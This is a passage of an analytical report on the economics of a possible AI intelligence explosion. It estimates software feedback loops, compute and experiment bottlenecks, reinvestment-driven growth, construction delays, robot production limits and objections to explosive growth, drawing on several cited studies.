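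AI researchers could also run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier on the number of experiments, and a constant multiplier doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. To keep an acceleration going, AI would have to learn to predict full-size results from ever smaller tests.

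Small-scale tests may miss the most important algorithmic improvements. Josephson (2025), presenting University of Chicago research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and check. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

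Developers were building larger models every year, which may be why so many of the methods they found work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small models, as university researchers already do. Estimates based on past progress may therefore overstate how much a fixed stock of chips would slow research.

Davidson also suggests choosing experiments better and writing more efficient code, but both have limits. If one experiment in ten now gives a useful result, choosing perfectly would give at most ten times as many. If a program runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. The gains from code have so far been modest in at least one well-known case, in which AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by one per cent.

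These gains multiply, though. To use invented numbers, if choosing experiments better gave a company ten times as many useful results, better code gave twice as many and smaller tests gave ten times as many, the company could run 200 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. This is why a shortage of experiments is more likely to end an acceleration than to prevent it from starting.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more pessimistic. They look at the return to research, the number of times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when research effort doubles. If AI labour were the only input, a return above 1 would be enough for an explosion. Their central estimate for language models is 1.89. But if the elasticity is 1 and computing has a weight of two thirds, doubling labour alone achieves only a third as much, which reduces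 the return to 0.63. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to find out how much experiments matter.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. The table lists four of these self-reported figures, collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
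|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity, April 2026 | about 4 times |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding AI internally, over six months to July 2026 | up 100-fold |

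None of these figures measures the pace of research. OpenAI's share must have started below 1 per cent, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, and it measures the company's spending rather than what it learned. Merged code is also a poor guide, because releases rose far less than the amount of code in the GitHub study.

People also find it hard to judge their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below what Anthropic's staff reported. A 2025 METR study measured experienced programmers' work and found that AI slowed them down, although the tools have improved a lot since.

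Anthropic's figure on research decisions is the most relevant to the bottleneck, because choosing better experiments saves computing. But a model that makes the better decision 64 per cent of the time is still far from never wasting an experiment.

Even accurate figures on today's speed-up would reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. If AI makes labour four times as productive, and labour and computing have equal weights, research effort rises 1.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.25-fold with an elasticity of 2. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which is consistent with either elasticity. The difference becomes obvious only when AI labour is far more abundant than it is now.

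One experiment suggests that AI labour runs into diminishing returns quickly. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measured how much faster the model trained as the agents spent more. The agents found the first savings cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that each further one per cent improvement cost about $2,500 of human labour. The result comes from a single agent run on a narrow task, and newer models may do better.

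### Whether the loop is strong enough

A different approach is to measure the whole loop without first settling what limits each part. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could now speed up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

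*return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1*

Each term is an elasticity, and their product is the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, each round of progress is more than enough to produce the next.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Models trained with 2.7 times as much computing have scored about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would have the same effect. Raising the score by one point therefore requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient, and so about 15 per cent more research. If a model that scores one point higher raises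 research productivity by more than 15 per cent, the acceleration sustains itself.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave its engineers no clear benefit. If their productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by about 9 per cent for each point. At 15 per cent per point, it would have risen roughly tenfold.

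The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high for the whole period. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 3 per cent per point.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of them added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

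The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result threefold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has a newer estimate, which also covers later stages of training, of a tenfold reduction. With the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But companies now use far more computing to run AI researchers, so research inputs may be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

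In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration could also start and then fade if AI can improve only some parts of training and the rest limit progress.

### More researchers or better ones

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat a large number of weak AI researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer-science students could replace one outstanding AI researcher. His model therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

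Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for a software-only intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, as weak links do in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks and has no more AI labour than before.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he compares the fall in the computing needed for a fixed task, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in the leading companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

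He measures capability by METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer, and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's longer test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate may be too high, because METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research.

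When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the cases in the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that improvement range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

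Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether they would be a bottleneck. The omission also affects the estimated returns, because he credits all past progress to growth in staff, although computing for experiments grew even faster. Ho and Whitfill give computing two thirds of the weight in research inputs, and using their growth rates would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8. An explosion would then look unlikely even before considering that the number of chips would stop growing.

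### How long each round takes

Even if the feedback loop is strong enough to cause an explosion, each cycle could take months. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the effect of this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most economic models treat progress as continuous, with AI improving itself at every instant. If progress accelerates enough in such a model, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but progress in the model becomes extremely fast just before that date.

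A company has to design, train and test a new model before it can use that model for research. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time. He shows that however large the improvement in each round, capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

Suppose each round doubles the speed of research and so halves the time the next round takes. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. In this model, infinitely many rounds would be complete after four years. Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The fourth round takes exactly that long and ends after three years and nine months. Every later round also takes three months, so research speed keeps growing 16-fold a year, but the growth rate stops rising.

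Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Limited computing raises the minimum, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can shorten a training run only by finding better algorithms or training a smaller model.

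The delay also makes an explosion harder to detect. Measurements of the loop's strength, such as the 9 per cent estimate, apply only to today's conditions. Ord points out that they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since the loop may weaken later or the generation time may stop falling. He suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

A limited acceleration could still be very fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress on a fixed stock of chips after AI has automated AI research. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times its recent pace and might be more than 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

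In the simulations, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from growth in computing. With computing fixed, software has to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its recent pace, and six times as fast to triple that pace. The same conversion applies to the caps calculated earlier, if we ignore for now that ideas get harder to find.

| Elasticity and weight of computing | Most that software progress could speed up | Overall progress compared with recent years |
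|---|---|---|
| 0.5, one half | 2 times | unchanged |
| 0.83, two thirds | 8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83, one half | 32 times | 16 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour would therefore only make up for the missing growth in chips. With 0.83, a company could make several years' progress in one year without any new chips, until ideas became too hard to find or each round of improvement couldn't get any shorter. Existing data can't show which case is right, but because there are many ways to use less computing on experiments, the lowest of the three elasticities is the least likely over the first year or two.

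## When AI output pays for more computing: the investment loop

A software-only explosion would need no new chips, but AI can also speed up its own growth through revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies sell what their chips produce, spend part of the revenue on more chips, buildings and power, then sell the additional output. This investment loop is slower than the software loop because every round includes construction. But it is less speculative, since companies already reinvest their revenue and the loop doesn't require AI that can do research.

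### What reinvested revenue can pay for

In its simplest form, the loop is

*growth of the computing stock = s × r − d*

where *s* is the share of revenue that goes into new computing, *r* is the yearly revenue per dollar of computing stock and *d* is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Suppose a company reinvests half its revenue, earns 80 cents a year per dollar of stock and scraps a fifth of its machines each year. Its stock then grows by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 per cent a year. If it reinvests continuously, the stock doubles in about 3.5 years.

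Revenue that satisfies investors may still be too low for the loop to grow. In the finance section's most favourable case, each dollar of capex had to bring in 24 cents a year in payments for computing, or about 40 cents from final customers, to satisfy investors. With *r* at 0.4, the company in the example doesn't grow at all, because the half of its revenue that it spends on machines, 20 cents per dollar of stock, only replaces those that wear out. To grow by 70 per cent a year, as hyperscalers' spending has since GPT-4, it would need yearly revenue of $1.80 per dollar of stock.

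Outside money has filled this gap so far. Cunningham and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue. If lenders lent 30 cents a year per dollar of stock, growth in the example would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Interest of 7 per cent, paid from money the company would otherwise reinvest, would cut growth to about 45 per cent, and debt would settle at about two thirds of the value of the stock. If the lenders then stopped lending, growth would fall to about 15 per cent, even if they never asked for repayment.

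The formula measures the stock of computing in dollars, so when chips improve, computing power grows faster than the dollar figure. If spending grows by 20 per cent a year and a dollar buys 45 per cent more computing each year, the amount of computing bought grows by 74 per cent a year.

But cheaper computing also lowers the price of AI output, which lowers *r*. To keep *r* at 80 cents, revenue must also grow by 20 per cent a year. If demand depended only on price, that would require a price elasticity of about 1.5. If the elasticity were 1 and nobody found new uses, revenue would stay level. The stock in the example would then stop growing once it had doubled in value, because *r* would have fallen to 40 cents.

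### What construction delays do to the loop

The formula also assumes that money becomes working machines at once. In reality, the computing that opens today depends on what the company earned when it placed the order, and a growing company earned less then. With a delay in years, the growth rate becomes

*growth = s × r × e^(−growth × delay) − d*

where *e* is about 2.72. The table solves this for a stock that loses a fifth of its value each year.

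| Revenue reinvested yearly per dollar of stock (*s* × *r*) | Doubling time with no delay | With a two-year delay | With a four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3.5 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |
| $1.20 | 8 months | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| $3.60 | 2.5 months | 1 year | 1.6 years |

Delays slow growth most when the loop is very profitable. Tripling the reinvested revenue from $1.20 to $3.60 makes the stock double more than three times as fast if there is no delay, but less than twice as fast if there is a four-year delay. Claims that AI will expand industry enormously fast therefore depend more on how quickly people can build than on how much AI earns.

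### Four models of the loop

Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combines the investment loop and the research loops in one simulation. Money pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, which raises output and attracts more money. Davidson treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. He also allows about a year for a new chip design to reach wide use. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. That estimate depends heavily on how much more computing the hardest tasks need than the easier ones, which nobody has measured.

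Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar structure, with three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, with frictions that make rapid scaling harder. The second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates how automation changes output, consumption and investment. People in the model choose how much to consume and invest, so *s* can rise when they expect AI to pay off, whereas spending in Davidson's simulation follows preset growth rates. Users can change *GATE*'s assumptions about frictions and about how well tasks substitute for each other, which makes the model better for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

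In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study how progress in one field of research helps others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent better software increases next year's gains in software by 0.6 per cent and in chips by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips increase next year's gains in chips by 0.6 per cent and in software by 0.5 per cent. Either field would slow down on its own, because its gains would grow by a smaller percentage than its technology. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the gains in each grow by 1.1 per cent, and progress accelerates. Higher output also helps by paying for more research.

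In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating software research completely and other sectors by only 5 per cent leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, because weak links slow growth when the remaining tasks are automated slowly. Ord showed that an infinite growth rate also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, and construction times won't do that.

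Cunningham and colleagues add two economic channels to their model of self-improvement. AI revenue can pay for larger training runs, which make models more capable, or for more research computing, which improves algorithms. They don't estimate how strong these channels are, partly because they expect them to work more slowly than the software loop. Their equations still provide a test for the first channel. Raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15 per cent more training compute, so this channel can accelerate growth by itself only if a one-point gain raises the money available for computing by more than about 15 per cent. At exactly that threshold, growth would be steady, as it is in the simple formula when *r* stays constant.

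A single company might pass this test. Its revenue would have to rise more than tenfold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold in a year. But better models caused only part of that rise, since the company also gained customers from rivals and obtained more chips to serve them. For the whole economy to pass, GDP would have to rise more than tenfold over the same 16 points, which didn't happen. The loop may therefore be speeding up growth at a few companies but not in the economy that pays them.

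### Software, chip designs and factories

AI can improve its own supply of computing in three ways, and they differ greatly in speed.

| What AI improves | Rough time for one round | What sets that time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | days to months | experiments and training runs |
| Chip designs | one to two years | making, testing and correcting sample chips |
| Factories and power plants | one and a half to five years, sometimes longer | construction, equipment and permits |

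Better software can run on every existing chip, while a better chip design affects only chips made afterwards. That delay matters little now, because the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so about 60 per cent of it was less than a year old. If the stock stopped growing and chips lasted five years, only a fifth would be new each year, and better designs would spread much more slowly.

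AI can shorten chip design, but it can't do much about the months a wafer spends in a fab, and each serious design mistake requires another fabrication run. Without new fabs, better designs can also add only a limited amount of computing, since Blackwell did only 15 to 25 per cent more arithmetic per die than its predecessor. Increasing computing hundreds or thousands of times would therefore require many more fabs and power plants.

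### The industrial explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that advanced AI could eventually make physical industry grow explosively too. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers, machines could mine materials, make parts and build more factories, including factories for robots and chips. Industry could then double repeatedly.

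They give two estimates of how fast this could go. High-tech factories and power plants now take about one to three years to build, if permits cause no delay. If a group of automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of the factories did this while the rest made other goods, the number of factories would grow by 75 per cent every two years and double in about 2.5 years.

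A rough check with the reinvestment formula gives a slightly slower result. A rich country's buildings and equipment are worth about three years of its output. If an automated economy reinvested three quarters of its output and lost 5 per cent of its capital a year, its capital would grow by 20 per cent a year (0.75 × 0.33 − 0.05) and double in 3.5 years, or in about five with a two-year construction delay. Running factories day and night would speed this up by producing more from the same capital.

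MacAskill and Moorhouse's second estimate starts from the profit on a robot. A robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers earning $50,000 a year each could work about five times as many hours as one employee, saving $250,000 a year. After perhaps $25,000 a year for electricity and maintenance, it would pay for itself in under six months. Owners who reinvested all their profit could double their number of robots every six months, if factories could keep up.

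Present robots are much too slow for this. Epoch AI finds that they typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task. A robot can work 20 hours every day, so it would do the work of 0.35 to 1.2 full-time employees. On the same wage and running costs, it would lose money at the lower end and take three years to pay for itself at the upper end. More robots would also push down the wages that each one saves, so even fast robots would become less profitable over time.

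MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industry could double in weeks or days at its peak, though they aren't confident that it would. Their evidence comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week and some floating plants in under two days. This shows that physics allows complicated machinery to replicate very fast, but it is poor evidence about factories. A fruit fly grows from food that already contains nearly everything it needs, whereas a fab depends on ultra-pure chemicals and machines from thousands of suppliers.

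The fastest industrial growth on record is much slower than that, except for single products. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which a war suddenly increased demand. In the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, tanks 4.5-fold and synthetic rubber 4.7-fold, so production doubled every five to eight months. Much of this growth came from taking workers, steel and car plants away from other products.

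Industries can't all grow by taking resources from each other. By the Federal Reserve's index, total American industrial output rose by about 120 per cent between 1939 and 1943, a doubling time of about three and a half years. Even that required a government directing the economy and a depression that had left many workers and factories idle. An industrial explosion that doubled all output every two or three years would be only somewhat faster than anything in this record, but a doubling time of months for all of industry has no precedent.

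### How fast factories could make robots

The robot industry is still tiny. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) puts the number at more than 20,000, but only about a tenth of them did real work. The rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment, so we can infer little about demand for useful robots from recent growth.

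Forecasts for humanoid robots vary widely. TrendForce (*China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, 2026) expects production in China, which makes most of these robots, to nearly double in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, at least four times the output of 2025, and 1.2 million in 2030. The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030.

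MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robot prices could fall as solar panel prices have, by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles. If shipments match the bank's forecast, that rate would reduce the cost of a robot's parts to roughly $7,500. The bank's higher figure seems more plausible, because robots contain motors, batteries and cameras that factories already make in huge numbers.

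Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that money is plentiful and that people still run the factories.

A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. These numbers are small compared with the world's car industry.

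Gears are the tightest limit. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Current production of the scarcest types could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. Reducer makers don't need clean rooms, so they can expand faster than chipmakers, and after such a jump in demand they could plausibly increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Robots with very dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers.

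| Humanoids made per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | plausible if reducer production expands aggressively |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

Even if the world added 10 million robots a year and each did one person's work, they would expand the world workforce of about 3.6 billion by only 0.3 per cent annually. But the computing industry could benefit much earlier than the rest of the economy. The United States has only about 800,000 electricians, so one or two million capable robots could relieve the shortage of construction workers if data-centre builders bought them first. The robots would not shorten the wait for lithography machines or large turbines until they could also make those.

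Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots. Such robots would speed up later rounds, but people have to build the first few million.

### Objections to explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this debate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), asking whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30 per cent a year. Their main argument in favour is that if chips and robots can do human work, an economy can double all its inputs through accumulation. This at least doubles output, and new ideas from a larger research workforce raise it further.

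They considered nine counterarguments and found that most would probably not prevent explosive growth. But they still thought that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, mainly because of regulation, physical bottlenecks and uncertainty about how fast automation would spread.

Regulation may be the hardest of these to predict. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that strict permitting would greatly weaken a country economically and militarily, and that a single country willing to waive it could outgrow all the others. Their argument is weaker for computing than for steel or cars, because a country that approved every data centre would still need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, and other governments can block the sale of both. But so far, opposition has only slightly reduced investment. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local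 opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion, about 12 per cent of what the four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026 alone.

Materials probably limit the speed of an expansion more than its eventual size. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels over 2 per cent of the oceans could raise the world's energy use about a hundredfold. With present designs, the panels would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated resources. Ordinary rock contains thousands of times more copper than that, but miners would have to process around 17,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Manufacturers would more likely switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. Heat is a firmer limit, because the planet would warm by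 about 25 degrees if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth.

People may also prefer that humans do some jobs, such as caring for the sick. As in the earlier example of human services, this preference would gradually slow an explosion in consumption. But it would hardly affect how fast machines could build chip factories, since few buyers care whether a person or a machine assembles an electrical transformer.

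Another objection is that machines don't buy anything, so if AI replaces workers, they lose the wages they used to buy its products. That income goes instead to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. When an economy reinvests three quarters of its output, factories also sell mainly to other factories. But investors build a factory only if they expect someone to want its products in the end. If a few owners receive most of the income, they might not want enough of those products, and investors who feared this would cut spending well before any machines sat idle.

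### What the limits do to an expansion

Limits on chips and power mostly affect when an expansion happens. A company growing on its own revenue, as in the example at the start, would buy 74 per cent more computing each year. Factories could not supply that much in the slow case, where chip output grows 50 per cent a year, but they could in the middle case, where it grows 89 per cent. Electricity would allow growth of 54 to 87 per cent a year if yearly additions of power grew by 10 per cent, so it could also support this expansion within that range. A much stronger loop would be held back by physical shortages, however profitable AI became, and each new fab or power line would take years to raise the limit.

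Outside money also lets companies expand sooner, before they have the revenue to fund it themselves. If investors lost confidence, companies could expand only as fast as their own revenue allowed. Investors might return a few years later if AI revenue kept growing, as they did after the telecoms crash.

Demand affects how large the stock can become. When revenue stops growing, so does the value of the computing stock, once replacing old machines uses up all the reinvested money. That happens at

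*largest stock = s × revenue / d*

The earlier ceilings based on the world's wage bill were $2 trillion and $9 trillion of AI revenue a year. If half of that revenue is reinvested and a fifth of the computing stock wears out each year, they would support stocks worth $5 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The lower ceiling allows investment of $1 trillion a year, less than analysts already expect from the hyperscalers and Oracle in 2027. The higher one allows $4.5 trillion. Better chips would keep increasing the amount of computing these sums buy.

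Both ceilings hold only if the world economy stays about its present size. An industrial explosion would raise them, because a larger economy could spend more on AI. But on Denain and Rivière's figures, there will be too few robots to raise the ceilings before the early 2030s, even if robots become capable at the end of 2027.
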